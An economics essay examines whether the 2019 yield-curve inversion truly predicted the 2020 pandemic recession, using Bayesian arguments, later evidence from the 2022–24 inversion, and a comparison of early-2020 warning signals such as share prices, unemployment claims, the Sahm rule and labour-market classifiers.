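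The Boston Fed note also discounted the inversion, but because monetary policy was still mildly stimulative in 2019 and the curve had inverted mainly through a fall in long yields. The note measures the stance of policy as the Fed's policy rate minus an estimate of the neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Before every recession from 1965 to 2009, the policy rate had been at least two percentage points above neutral. Including the stance cut the estimated probability of recession from about 55 to 30 percent. The neutral rate estimate uses data from later years, so a forecaster in 2019 would have had a rougher one.

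The near-term forward spread covers a shorter stretch of the curve. *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), published by the Chicago Fed, defines it as

$$\text{NTFS}_t=f_t^{(6)}-y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the current 3-month Treasury rate and $f_t^{(6)}$ is the 3-month rate that bond prices imply for six quarters ahead. Because it looks only 18 months ahead, it largely avoids the ten-year term premium and measures how far investors expect the Fed to raise or cut rates. It was negative in the summer of 2019 as well, so the term premium cannot have been the whole story. Investors did expect cuts, though they may have expected the Fed to be insuring against a trade war and not fighting a recession.

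Macroeconomic uncertainty, a measure of how hard a large set of economic series is to predict at a given time, lowered the probability of a 2019 recession that Ercolani and Natoli (2020) estimated with data up to the end of 2018. They found in *Forecasting US Recessions* that this measure predicted recessions better than the yield curve up to seven months ahead and was second only to the curve at longer horizons.

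Figures on the state of the economy at the time were mixed. Jones cited a model based on jobs, production, income and sales that put the chance that the US was already in recession in July 2019 at 1.5 percent. Unemployment was 3.7 percent and claims for unemployment insurance were extremely low. But manufacturing contracted in August for the first time in three years, and the bank UBS told clients that tariffs would cut growth to 0.3 percent in the second quarter of 2020. Jones listed the main causes of US recessions over the past century as industrial imbalances, oil shocks, tight money, financial crises and cuts in government spending after wars, but did not include epidemics.

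### Whether the recession proves the curve right

Readers of Econbrowser disagreed in October 2020 about whether the inversion had predicted the recession. One said the economy had been slowing before the outbreak and a recession had followed as indicated, so the curve deserved credit, perhaps with a qualification. Another said the inversion had nothing to do with the recession. Chinn's post acknowledged that, without the pandemic, the 2019 inversion might have been a false positive.

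Let $p$ be the probability of a recession from economic causes over the coming year, and $h$ the hazard of a pandemic severe enough to cause one. If the two are independent,

$$P(\text{recession})=p+(1-p)h.$$

This is the formula $\lambda q+(1-\lambda)r$ from the first section, with a pandemic certain to bring recession ($q=1$). With $p=0.38$ and $h=0.02$, the total is 0.392. (This treats the New York Fed's figure for August 2020 as a probability for the whole year.)

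Suppose that one economist believed the yield curve and put $p$ at 0.38, while another trusted the lowest premium-adjusted figure and put it at 0.04. With $h=0.02$, the formula gives total probabilities of 0.392 and 0.059. Someone who knew only that a recession had occurred would calculate

$$\frac{P(\text{recession}\mid p=0.38)}{P(\text{recession}\mid p=0.04)}=\frac{0.392}{0.059}\approx 6.6.$$

Starting from even odds, that person would now be 87 percent sure that the higher estimate was right. People who count 2020 as a success for the curve are in effect reasoning the same way.

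The calculation omits something everybody knows, which is that a pandemic occurred. The chance of a pandemic was $h$ on either view, and once it struck, a recession was certain on either view. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{pandemic and recession}\mid p=0.38)}{P(\text{pandemic and recession}\mid p=0.04)}=\frac{h\times 1}{h\times 1}=1.$$

The recession therefore provides no evidence about $p$, so even odds remain unchanged. By the same reasoning, if the pandemic had struck when the yield curve was steep, the recession would not have counted as a miss.

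The months before the pandemic slightly favor the lower of the two probabilities. No recession had started by the end of February 2020. If both probabilities refer to a recession starting in the year from September 2019, with the risk spread evenly, the chance of that was 81 percent under the higher estimate and 98 percent under the lower. If the two estimates were considered equally likely to be right beforehand, the higher one now has about a 45 percent chance of being right. The true shift is probably smaller, because recessions often begin a year or more after an inversion.

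The inversion may also have correctly signaled a risk of recession that the Fed then removed. The Fed cut rates twice in the third quarter of 2019, and the inversion ended in early October. But according to the Boston Fed note, some earlier recessions began after the curve had already returned to normal, so the end of the inversion did not show that the risk had passed, and the pandemic made it impossible to find out whether a recession would have come without it.

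### How often a pandemic might cause a recession

Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600 for *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (PNAS, 2021). They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by world population and by duration. Most epidemics were small, but extreme ones were far more frequent than they would be if intensity followed a bell curve. The number of epidemics per year also changed over the centuries, so the risk of an epidemic cannot be treated as constant.

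They put the lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid at about 38 percent (the match with the New York Fed's number is a coincidence), or about 0.6 percent a year over 75 years. Duke University's announcement of the study gave about 2 percent a year, which would make the lifetime chance nearly 80 percent. They also warn that the annual probability could as much as triple in the coming decades as new diseases emerge from animals more often.

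These estimates measure deaths, but the question here is about recessions. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more worldwide, but governments did not close large parts of their economies. Economic damage depends on how people and governments react, and seventeenth-century reactions are a poor guide to modern ones.

A cruder method is to count the recessions that a pandemic might have caused. The NBER's chronology has at most one in the 165 years to the end of 2019, the recession of 1918–19, and even that one is doubtful because the First World War was ending at the same time. One event in 165 years is a rate of 0.6 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 3.4 percent.

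The top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, but with $p=0.38$, moving from bottom to top raises the total one-year probability only from 38.0 to 40.1 percent. The disagreement about $p$ matters much more, since the readings in the table range from 18 to 55 percent. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one recession-causing pandemic is 0.2 percent at the bottom of the range and 29 percent at the top.

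### Whether a fragile economy falls further

The recession is weak evidence that the 2019 inversion was a warning, even if inversions measure vulnerability. Defenders of the curve can argue that the virus caused the recession but that an economy already weakened by a trade war fell further than a healthy one would have. If so, the state of the economy may also affect whether a pandemic causes a recession at all. But if a fragile economy were certain to go into recession and a sound one had a 90 percent chance, the recession would raise the probability that the economy had been fragile only from 50 to 53 percent.

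The depth of the fall might still depend on the state of the economy. Research on growth-at-risk examines this possibility. Growth-at-risk is the growth rate that the economy has only a small chance, typically 5 percent, of falling below. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, estimated it with quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits the average outcome, whereas a quantile regression for the 5 percent level chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

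$$\sum_t \rho(y_{t+k}-x_t'\beta),\qquad \rho(u)=\begin{cases}0.05\,u & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ 0.95\,|u| & \text{if } u<0,\end{cases}$$

where $y_{t+k}$ is output growth $k$ quarters ahead and $x_t$ contains current growth and an index of financial conditions. An outcome below the fitted line costs 19 times as much as an equally distant outcome above it, so the line settles where about 5 percent of outcomes lie below.

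Research has found that when credit tightens and markets become strained, average growth falls and the bad possible outcomes get much worse, while the good ones hardly change. If this is right, the state of the financial system affects how much damage a shock can do, even when the shock is unpredictable.

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *When Is Growth at Risk?* They tested many financial and economic variables and found that none gave a robust and precise advance warning of tail risk. Their estimates of average growth were usable, but those of the spread and skew around it were too imprecise to rely on. Part of the difficulty is that severe downturns are rare. A 5 percent quantile estimated on 45 years of quarterly data depends mostly on about nine observations.

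Even if Adrian and colleagues are right about growth-at-risk, their argument gives little support to the view that the inversion was a warning. Jones reported in September 2019 that an index of US financial conditions, based on share prices, interest-rate spreads and market volatility, was accommodative and well above its levels before the two previous recessions. By that measure the economy was not especially fragile. The job losses also fit the pandemic shock better than a pre-existing weakness. Trade-war damage was concentrated in manufacturing, but the largest job losses in April 2020 were in leisure and hospitality.

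### The inversion that no recession followed

The yield curve inverted again in late 2022, after the Fed had raised rates quickly to bring down inflation, and stayed inverted until late 2024. No recession followed. This is a better test of the yield curve as a predictor than 2019, because no pandemic determined the outcome.

The later inversion was also a stronger signal than the one in 2019. In mid-2022 the Chicago Fed study found that the near-term forward spread still implied almost no risk of recession within a year, but it projected a probability of about 35 percent by 2023 if interest rates followed a moderate path. Under tighter policy the probability approached 60 percent, a level that recessions had generally followed. Forecasters at the time expected the policy rate to reach about 3.5 percent in 2023, but the Fed raised it above 5. The Boston Fed had discounted the 2019 signal because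 policy was still loose, and that was no longer the case.

Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, described a modified yield-curve model whose estimated probability of recession had fallen from 83 to 75 percent. The confidence interval of 67 to 82 percent accounted for uncertainty about the model's weights but not for the possibility that the relation between the yield curve and recessions had changed. If the model was right, the chance of no recession was 25 percent. If the inversion meant nothing and the risk of recession was an ordinary 15 percent, the chance of no recession was 85 percent. The absence of a recession therefore substantially lowers an initial 50 percent confidence in the model, to about 23 percent. The 2020 recession should not have changed that confidence.

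The curve's record depends on how one counts 2019. According to Econbrowser, the 10-year minus 3-month spread was negative before seven of the last eight recessions including 2020, or all eight if the near-inversion of 1989 counts. Leaving out 1989 and including the false alarm of 1966, inversions followed by recession come to:

| Treatment of 2019 | Up to 2020 | Including 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
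| Success | 7 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| False alarm | 6 of 8 | 6 of 9 |
| Excluded | 6 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

The Bayesian calculation supports the last row, where the success rate falls from 86 to 75 percent. That is still far above the ordinary risk of recession, but it is based on only eight cases.

The model's record worsens when it is re-estimated on newer data. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, used the term spread and a short-term rate, with a probability threshold of 33 percent. Estimated on data up to 2018, the model caught every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, which Chinn set aside as untypical, but gave a false alarm for 2024. Estimated on the full sample, it still gave the false alarm and also missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. The long false alarm had reduced the estimated weight on the spread, so shallow inversions no longer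 pushed the probability over the threshold.

In a paper summarised in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), Chinn and Laurent Ferrara looked for an explanation. They compared models by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than a constant probability and approaches 1 for a perfect fit. The spread alone scored 0.26 on the full sample. Adding an estimate of the term premium made little difference, which weakens the case for the 18 percent reading of 2019. Adding the debt-service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, raised the score to 0.57 and removed the false alarm of 2024.

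When estimated only on data from before 2020, the model with the debt-service ratio predicts the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09, but neither the 2020 recession nor one in 2024. If high interest rates cause recessions mainly when debts are already a heavy burden, the 2019 inversion and the later one were both false alarms, and the pandemic recession only made the first look correct. The model's results are the best available evidence that $p$ was low in 2019. Borio and colleagues had already proposed the debt-service ratio as a recession predictor in 2020, so the idea was not devised to explain why no recession came in 2024.

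Still, the model had only a handful of recessions to fit, and a version of it gave less reassuring results before the outcome was known. Econbrowser's *Is a Recession Still Coming?* (2025) put the probability of recession in March 2025 at 44 percent, using the term spread alone. Adding the debt-service ratio and a foreign term spread lowered the March estimate to 35 percent and gave 38 percent for August 2025. These two estimates are below the 40 percent threshold Chinn used in 2019 but above the 33 percent threshold of 2026.

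Other tests are mixed. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, found that the yield spread and financial conditions did relatively well at the longer horizons in the main survey of professional forecasters. However, the spread inverted in late 2022, so most of the resulting wrong one-year-ahead forecasts were for 2024 and 2025, after their evaluation ended in 2023. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* compared the US with other OECD countries. In 2022 the curve inverted in every country compared except Japan, but recession did not consistently follow.

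### The gauges in late 2026

By 2026 the yield curve sloped upward again. In its 5 August update, the New York Fed reported a July spread of 0.78 percentage points and estimated a 15.2 percent probability of recession in July 2027. That probability is close to the long-run share of months spent in recession, so it does not indicate unusually low risk.

More recent indicators did not signal a recession either. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) put the 10-year minus 2-year spread at 0.27 points on 13 November, unemployment at 4.1 percent and average weekly claims for unemployment insurance at 195,000. The Sahm rule, which compares average unemployment over three months with its lowest three-month average of the past year, stood at zero, below its alarm level of half a percentage point. Chinn (2026) reported in *November Survey of Professional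 Forecasters on GDP Growth* that the survey's respondents expected growth to continue and saw little risk of a fall in output.

According to Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics warned of growing risks beneath the strong figures and of an economy late in its cycle.

In November 2026, the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's business school asked macroeconomists when the next recession would start and what would cause it. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the most common answer for the start was 2029 or later, and that the likely cause was a collapse in spending on artificial intelligence. The largest data-centre companies planned to invest $500 billion more than in 2026. Econbrowser notes that a collapse in this spending would be hard to separate from a stock-market crash, since technology companies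 make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500.

The yield curve is of little use for forecasting as far ahead as 2029. *Unpredictable Recessions* (Miller, 2021) tested whether the term spreads that bond prices imply for future dates predict recessions after those dates, and found little information beyond a couple of years. An investment collapse would at least be an economic cause, and the data on the usual indicators already include one. A slump in technology investment led to the recession of 2001, and the curve had inverted the year before.

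The yield curve and the unemployment rate do not measure the risk of a pandemic. If a dangerous new virus began to spread abroad, neither would reflect it until investors or employers reacted.

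## Which signals moved first in early 2020

The earliest signs of trouble came from doctors in Wuhan, nine weeks before the recession began and more than five months before NBER announced it. Share prices reacted next, then claims for unemployment insurance, then the unemployment rate. The doctors' reports contained no information about jobs, while the record number of unemployment claims showed that a downturn had already started.

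Lead times in this section are measured to both 1 March 2020, the start of the first recession month, and 8 June, the day of NBER's announcement. Most of the fall in activity came after mid-March, so even a signal from early March preceded most of it.

### Outbreak reports

Nobody forecast when the outbreak would happen. The closest thing to a forecast was a March 2019 study by researchers in Wuhan, quoted in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020). The researchers expected future outbreaks of SARS-like coronaviruses to come from bats, with an increased probability of one in China, but gave no date.

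The first reports described an outbreak already under way. ProMED, an email service that specialists use to share news of infectious diseases, posted a notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and airline data for signs of disease, alerted its clients on 31 December. The World Health Organization (WHO) received its first report of the cases the same day, and on 1 January the Chinese authorities closed the seafood market they suspected was the source.

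In January 2020, few people outside public health saw the new coronavirus as an economic matter. The World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks, published on 15 January, ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and rated them quite unlikely (Ramelli and Wagner 2020, VoxEU).

On 20 January China confirmed that the virus passed from person to person. *The COVID-19 Outbreak and Affected Countries Stock Markets Response* dates the ban on travel from Wuhan to 23 January, the WHO's declaration of a global emergency to 30 January and its description of the outbreak as a pandemic to 11 March.

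The emergency declaration came a month before the recession, but it was only the sixth of its kind. The WHO had made the earlier five for swine flu in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Ebola again in 2019, and none of those outbreaks caused a US recession. A crude way to turn this record into a probability is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the five failures, which gives 1/7, or about 14 percent. If the ordinary risk of recession was 15 percent, the total would then be

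$$0.14+(1-0.14)\times 0.15\approx 0.27.$$

Even this estimate is high, because the method assumes a probability of one half before any declaration. A forecaster who took the declaration seriously on 30 January could have justified raising the probability of recession, but hardly predicting one.

### Shares of firms that traded with China

Investors had money at stake and could react to the outbreak within minutes, so share prices may have been an early sign of its economic effects. Ramelli and Wagner studied non-financial US firms in the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98 percent of the US stock market by value. They divided early 2020 into three periods: "Incubation" (2 to 17 January), "Outbreak" (20 January to 21 February) and "Fever" (24 February to 20 March).

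They measured a firm's exposure to China by how often its annual report mentioned buying from or selling to that country. About 42 percent of the firms had some exposure. They then compared the returns of more and less exposed firms within the same industry, allowing for size, profitability and other characteristics. In some of the tests they also removed the part of each return that the general market could explain:

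$$\text{adjusted return}_{it}=(R_{it}-r_t)-\beta_i(R_{mt}-r_t).$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market, and $r_t$ is the return on Treasury bills. The coefficient $\beta_i$, estimated from 2019 data, measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market.

Over the Incubation and Outbreak periods together, firms with any exposure to China returned 2.27 percentage points less than comparable firms. The effect was strongest in the Outbreak period, when a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered returns by 1.36 points. The adjusted returns of exposed firms were already slightly lower in the Incubation period, before United Airlines became the first US company to discuss the virus on a conference call with investors, on 22 January.

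In their March summary, Ramelli and Wagner put more weight on early January, reporting that about half of the effect of relying on Chinese suppliers, measured up to 21 February, had appeared in the first part of that month. They suggested that sophisticated investors had begun to price in disruption. They also estimated a larger gap between exposed and other firms, 5.3 percentage points within industries between 2 January and 6 March. The estimated effect depends a good deal on the version and the dates covered.

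Another possible cause of the early January movement is the trade agreement that China and the US signed on 15 January. Ramelli and Wagner argue that the agreement should have helped firms that export to China, which makes the fall in those firms' shares more telling. But it left most tariffs in place and did little for importers, so shares of firms with Chinese suppliers may have fallen partly because investors were disappointed.

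The evidence from late January is firmer. Ship-tracking data that Ramelli and Wagner cite show Chinese exports falling steeply toward the end of January and partly recovering in early March. Share prices of exposed firms moved a few weeks before both turns.

### When investors priced in a recession

Investors expected disrupted trade with China well before they expected a recession in the United States. Ramelli and Wagner found that shares in consumer services performed neutrally until 21 February and then dropped severely, while shares in food retailers lagged at first and then surged. Consumer services shares should have fallen in January if investors had foreseen then that Americans would stop going to restaurants and hotels.

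The S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February, which is compatible with some concern among investors about a pandemic recession, but not with a widespread belief that one was likely. Suppose such a recession would cut share values by 35 percent. If investors raised its probability from zero to 10 percent, prices should fall by only 3.5 percent, which good news about something else could easily offset. If they raised it to 50 percent, prices should fall by 17.5 percent, and a record would be hard to explain.

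Stocks began their steep fall on Monday 24 February, the first trading day after Italy had put almost 50,000 people under lockdown. By 20 March the average firm's stock in Ramelli and Wagner's sample had lost 39 percent since the start of the year, nearly all of it in those four weeks. Investors were reacting to public news, and not especially fast. By 24 February, five weeks had passed since China confirmed transmission between people and a month since it closed off Wuhan. Still, the fall began six days before the first month of the recession and about three weeks before most of the layoffs.

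Prices also reflected how investors expected the damage to spread. From late February, shares in firms with large debts or little cash did worse than others in the same industry. A one-standard-deviation increase in debt relative to assets lowered a firm's return by about 3 percentage points, and low cash holdings had an effect of similar size. Neither would matter much if every sound firm could borrow freely, so investors apparently feared that credit would become scarce. The effect of debt was especially strong in the week of 9 March. On 16 March the VIX, which measures the volatility that option prices imply for the next month, passed its record from the financial crisis.

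A fall in share prices mixes lower expected profits with greater fear. Gormsen and Koijen (2020), in *Coronavirus*, separated the two with dividend futures, contracts that pay the dividends of a stock index in one particular year. If $D_{t+n}$ is the dividend paid $n$ years from now and $\theta_t$ the yearly premium that investors demand for bearing its risk, the futures price is

$$F_t=E_t[D_{t+n}]\,e^{-n\theta_t}.$$

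Between an earlier date 0 and date $t$, for dividends of the same maturity,

$$\ln\frac{F_t}{F_0}=\ln\frac{E_t[D_{t+n}]}{E_0[D_n]}-n(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

If the premium rises in a crisis, expected dividends must have fallen by less than the futures price. If the futures price drops 20 percent, for example, investors expect dividends to be at most 20 percent lower. The market price therefore gives a lower bound on expected growth without a forecasting model. To get an actual forecast, Gormsen and Koijen add a model that relates futures prices to later dividends.

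On 20 July 2020 they forecast that US dividends would fall by 8 percent over the year. According to Ramelli and Wagner's summary of the work, share prices had dropped by far more than the change in expected growth could justify, and the rest of the drop came from investors discounting future income more heavily. Anyone who read the March fall in share prices as a forecast of output would have overestimated the damage.

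The link between the virus and share prices did not last either. Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund (2021), in *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction*, looked for a structural break in weekly returns from 61 countries between 3 January and 25 September 2020. A simplified version of their model is

$$R_{it}=\beta'x_{it}+\delta'x_{it}\,1(t>b)+e_{it},$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return in country $i$ in week $t$, $x_{it}$ contains measures of the pandemic, $b$ is the last week before the break and $\delta$ is the change in the effect. Instead of choosing $b$ from a list of famous events, they tried the possible weeks and kept the one that left the smallest errors. Having many countries helps, because a single country's returns are too noisy to date a break precisely.

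They placed the break in the first week of April. Bad news about the pandemic lowered returns before then, but the estimated effect afterwards was zero, although cases and deaths were still rising. They suggested that the reason was central banks' asset purchases, announced in the second half of March. By May, share prices were rising, but they didn't track the epidemic and were a poor guide to the state of the economy.

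### Weekly and daily activity data

On 19 March, the Labor Department reported 281,000 new claims for unemployment insurance in the week to 14 March. This was a sharp rise of 70,000 from the week before, but not yet proof of a recession. Evidence that the recession had begun came on 26 March, when the department reported 3.28 million new claims for the following week. The previous record, set in October 1982, was 695,000.

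Unemployment claims are timely because people file them soon after losing a job and state offices count them every week. The monthly job surveys for March largely missed the layoffs. The record claims figure came out 25 days after the recession's official start and 74 days before NBER's announcement.

One series can mislead, for instance when a hurricane closes workplaces, so economists also combine several. Lewis, Mertens and Stock built the Weekly Economic Index for the US from series such as rail traffic, electricity output and unemployment claims, as *Economic analysis using higher-frequency time series* describes. Such indexes usually take the first principal component of the data. If $x_t$ lists the series after they have been put on a common scale, the weights $w$ solve

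$$\max_w \operatorname{Var}(w'x_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w'w=1.$$

The index, $w'x_t$, is the weighted sum that captures as much of its components' joint movement as possible. A railway strike changes the index little because it moves only one component, whereas a recession moves most of them.

Weekly data have strong seasonal patterns, so the index compares each week with the same week a year earlier. This simple method works well when a collapse begins. A year later, it makes ordinary activity look like a boom, because the comparison is with the depressed weeks of 2020.

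Economists developed the index during the pandemic, so nobody was watching it in February 2020. The same is true of the Swiss "fever curve" in Burri and Kaufmann's *A daily fever curve for the Swiss economy*. The curve is a principal component of financial prices and of the tone of Swiss newspaper articles, and it is available with a one-day delay. They find that it tracks Swiss output well. *Covid-19 outbreak and beyond* describes another quick measure, based on Swiss electricity use, which shifted down significantly on 13 March.

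Search data can replace news articles as a signal. The OECD's Weekly Tracker uses machine learning to estimate output from about 250 categories of Google searches, including "unemployment benefits", "food bank" and "recession". According to *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes*, the algorithm learns from official GDP figures and uses only searches on economic subjects, not health.

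Text and search data can help forecasters recognise a recession sooner, but they are unlikely to help much in predicting one. People look up unemployment benefits when they have lost a job or fear losing one, and journalists write about empty shops after customers have stopped coming. Text also offers no particular advantage when a recession has an unfamiliar cause. An index that counts economic words would have missed the reports from Wuhan in January, and there was no earlier recession from which forecasters could have estimated how much weight to give disease words.

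### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm proposed her rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households at the start of a recession. It uses only the unemployment rate $u_t$. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*, write it as

$$\bar u_t=\frac{u_t+u_{t-1}+u_{t-2}}{3},\qquad \text{Sahm}_t=\bar u_t-\min_{0\le s\le 12}\bar u_{t-s}.$$

The rule signals a recession when the result reaches 0.5 percentage points. The average removes small monthly fluctuations, and comparing it with its own recent low avoids the need to estimate a normal unemployment rate.

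In March 2020 the indicator was about 0.3. The jump in unemployment in April raised the three-month average to $(3.5+4.4+14.7)/3\approx 7.5$, about 4 points above its low, or eight times the threshold. BLS published the April figure on 8 May, ten weeks after the recession began and a month before NBER's announcement. By then the signal was of little use for its original purpose, because the $2 trillion relief bill had become law on 27 March.

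The pandemic recession was the first since Sahm published the rule, so it counts as an out-of-sample success, though an easy one. The rule's only other signal since publication, from the July 2024 figures, was a false alarm. Applying the rule to older US data, Sikand and Zhang find further false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959. During the 1934 false alarm, the indicator reached nearly 4 points, about as high as in April 2020.

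### Michaillat's classifiers

Adding a second measure of the labour market can reduce false alarms. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, combines unemployment with the vacancy rate, the number of job openings as a share of the labour force. In a recession, unemployment rises and vacancies fall. The two measures come from separate surveys, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Statisticians also revise both very little.

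Michaillat first turns the two series into 95,832 indicators. They differ in how heavily they smooth the data, how far back they look for a low or high, whether they measure changes in points or in percent, and how they combine the two series. The one that matters for 2020 smooths each series by giving the newest month a weight of 0.2,

$$\bar u_t=0.2\,u_t+0.8\,\bar u_{t-1},\qquad \bar v_t=0.2\,v_t+0.8\,\bar v_{t-1},$$

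and then takes the smaller of two changes, the rise in unemployment from its recent low and the fall in vacancies from their recent high:

$$i_t=\min\left(\bar u_t-\min_{0\le k\le 2}\bar u_{t-k},\ \ \max_{0\le k\le 2}\bar v_{t-k}-\bar v_t\right).$$

Taking the minimum means that the indicator is high only if both series have worsened.

Michaillat then tries 10,000 thresholds for each indicator and keeps the "perfect" ones, which detect every recession in the training data, in the right order and without a false alarm. For one indicator, the thresholds that produce the right number of signals form a band from $\zeta_l$ to $\zeta_h$. Below the band, some slowdown would have counted as a recession. Above it, the rule would have missed a recession. The data cannot show where in the band the true threshold lies, so Michaillat treats every point as equally likely, which gives a recession probability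 of

$$P_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i_t<\zeta_l\\ (i_t-\zeta_l)/(\zeta_h-\zeta_l) & \text{if } \zeta_l\le i_t\le \zeta_h\\ 1 & \text{if } i_t>\zeta_h.\end{cases}$$

Once the probability has risen, it cannot fall until the indicator returns to zero. The first positive reading is the early warning, and a reading of 1 is the final warning.

With data from April 1929 to December 2014, 1,917 classifiers were perfect. They all fit the past without error, so the past fit cannot decide between them. Michaillat therefore compares 34 methods of choosing. One picks the classifier whose early warnings came soonest on average, another the one with the widest band, another the one whose final warnings came soonest, and some average the results of several classifiers. Each method has to choose using only data up to a cut-off date and then face the next recession. Its score is the total shortfall from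 certainty during the recession months,

$$S=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{recession}}(1-P_t).$$

The method with the lowest, and therefore best, average score over the five tests completed by the end of 2014 was to use the single classifier whose final warnings came soonest. This method selected the indicator above, with thresholds of 0.066 and 0.118 percentage points.

That classifier gave an early warning in April 2020, and its recession probability reached 100 percent in May. Its score for the pandemic was 1.13 and the probability was still zero in March, so the April reading must have been 87 percent. Michaillat counts these warnings as two months and one month ahead of NBER's announcement. But by Michaillat's timetable, each month's figures come out in the first week of the next month. A user would have received the early warning in early May, about a month before the announcement, and the final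 warning in early June, only a few days before it.

The vacancy data delayed the warning by a month. The rise in unemployment in March lifted the smoothed rate by about 0.16 points, already above the upper threshold. But Michaillat pairs each month's unemployment with the job openings that BLS reports for the previous month, to line up the two surveys better. The February openings had not yet fallen, so the minimum of the two changes stayed low.

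Choosing classifiers for early warnings would not have helped. The single classifier with the earliest warnings before 2015 scored 2.00, the worst possible result, so its recession probability was zero in both March and April. The classifier with the most consistent timing scored better, at 0.88. Its probabilities for the two months must have added up to 1.12, and since April's could not exceed 100 percent, March's was at least 12 percent.

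The classifier that detected the pandemic recession also gave a false alarm. Its recession probability turned positive in October 2023 and reached 100 percent in July 2024. Vacancies fell as unemployment rose, so requiring both changes did not prevent the mistake. Industrial production was also shrinking for part of that time, and Michaillat considers the error understandable.

Adding the slowdown to the training data reduced the number of perfect classifiers from 1,521 to 1,028. The procedure now selects a different classifier with a band from 0.47 to 0.53 points, so only 0.06 points separate the slowdown of 2023–24 from the mildest recession signal since 1929. A future slowdown could easily be misclassified as a recession. The new classifier gave a recession probability of zero in August 2026. None of the 4,356 indicators that use unemployment alone is perfect over the whole period, so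 no variant of the Sahm rule in that set could have done as well.

Across the six recessions since 1980, the simulated early warnings came an average of 1.2 months after the recession started, and the final warnings 4.8 months after. Each choice in the simulation uses only earlier data, but Michaillat designed the set of indicators after seeing all of these recessions, as the paper acknowledges. The 2020 result is also weak evidence of skill because, as Michaillat writes of the pandemic's onset, "there was no doubt that a recession had started." The case for the method depends more on the Great Recession, when its final warning came four months before NBER's announcement.

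Output data are slower. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) applied an earlier version of Michaillat's method to GDP figures as first published. On average, the selected classifiers signalled recessions about three months after they began. With that delay, a two-month recession would end before the signal came.

### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

Sikand and Zhang also adapted the labour-market method to Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami struck in March 2011. Factory output fell by roughly 15 percent that month, but an official recession did not follow at once. Japan's Economic and Social Research Institute, which dates the country's business cycles, places the next peak in March 2012 and announced that date only in August 2013.

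Japan therefore provides two tests of a rule built for ordinary downturns. The rule should give no signal in 2011, when production collapsed and recovered without an official recession, and it should give one in 2012. The six classifiers that Sikand and Zhang select pass both tests, with no false alarms between 1970 and 2021. They date the start of the 2012 recession to between one month before and three months after the official date. The Sahm rule with its US threshold missed that recession and detected only 4 of Japan's 11, because Japanese unemployment moves much less than US unemployment.

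The classifiers passed partly because Sikand and Zhang kept only those that were right about every episode, including 2011 and 2012. Their out-of-sample tests are more informative. Classifiers chosen with data up to 2004 detected all three later recessions, on average about four months early, but gave one false alarm. Those chosen with data up to 1994 gave two false alarms and were 23 months late on average.

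Sikand and Zhang doubted whether the 2012 recession belonged in the training data, because it combined reconstruction, supply disruptions and an ordinary weakening. Leaving it out raised the average delay from almost zero to about two months and lowered the estimated probability of a recession in 2025 from nearly 100 to about 80 percent. This sensitivity to one mild episode is a reason for caution about both probabilities. The institute has taken 26.5 months on average to announce a peak, so it is too early to know whether Japan had a recession in 2025.

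The Japanese results do not test whether the classifiers could detect the pandemic shock. Sikand and Zhang report that classifiers trained up to 2014 detected "the 2020 recession" with a delay of 0.7 months, but the official recession had started after a peak in October 2018. The economy had been shrinking for more than a year when Covid arrived, and a classifier that already signals a recession cannot detect a new shock.

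After the earthquake, Japanese firms largely kept their workers while factories stood idle, whereas American firms laid off millions during the pandemic. A labour-market rule detects an outside shock only if it causes job losses, and only after they occur.

### Lead times and false alarms

The table gives the date each signal became public. Every signal that came before March 2020 had either a long record of false alarms about recessions or no record at all. The most reliable signal, new unemployment claims, came after the recession had begun.

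| Signal | Date | Relative to 1 March 2020 | Before NBER's announcement | Evidence of | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED, BlueDot and WHO reports | 30–31 December 2019 | 9 weeks before | 23 weeks | An existing outbreak | Very many; most outbreaks stay small |
| Fall in shares exposed to China | Clear from 21 January | 6 weeks before | 20 weeks | Disrupted trade | No earlier record; Ramelli and Wagner measured it for this episode |
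| WHO global emergency | 30 January | 4 weeks before | 19 weeks | International spread | All five earlier declarations |
| General fall in share prices | 24 February | 6 days before | 15 weeks | Expected economic damage | Frequent, including 1987 and 2018 |
| Record VIX | 16 March | 2 weeks after | 12 weeks | Financial stress | None at this level, but many smaller spikes |
| Record unemployment claims | 26 March | 4 weeks after | 11 weeks | Layoffs under way | None near this level |
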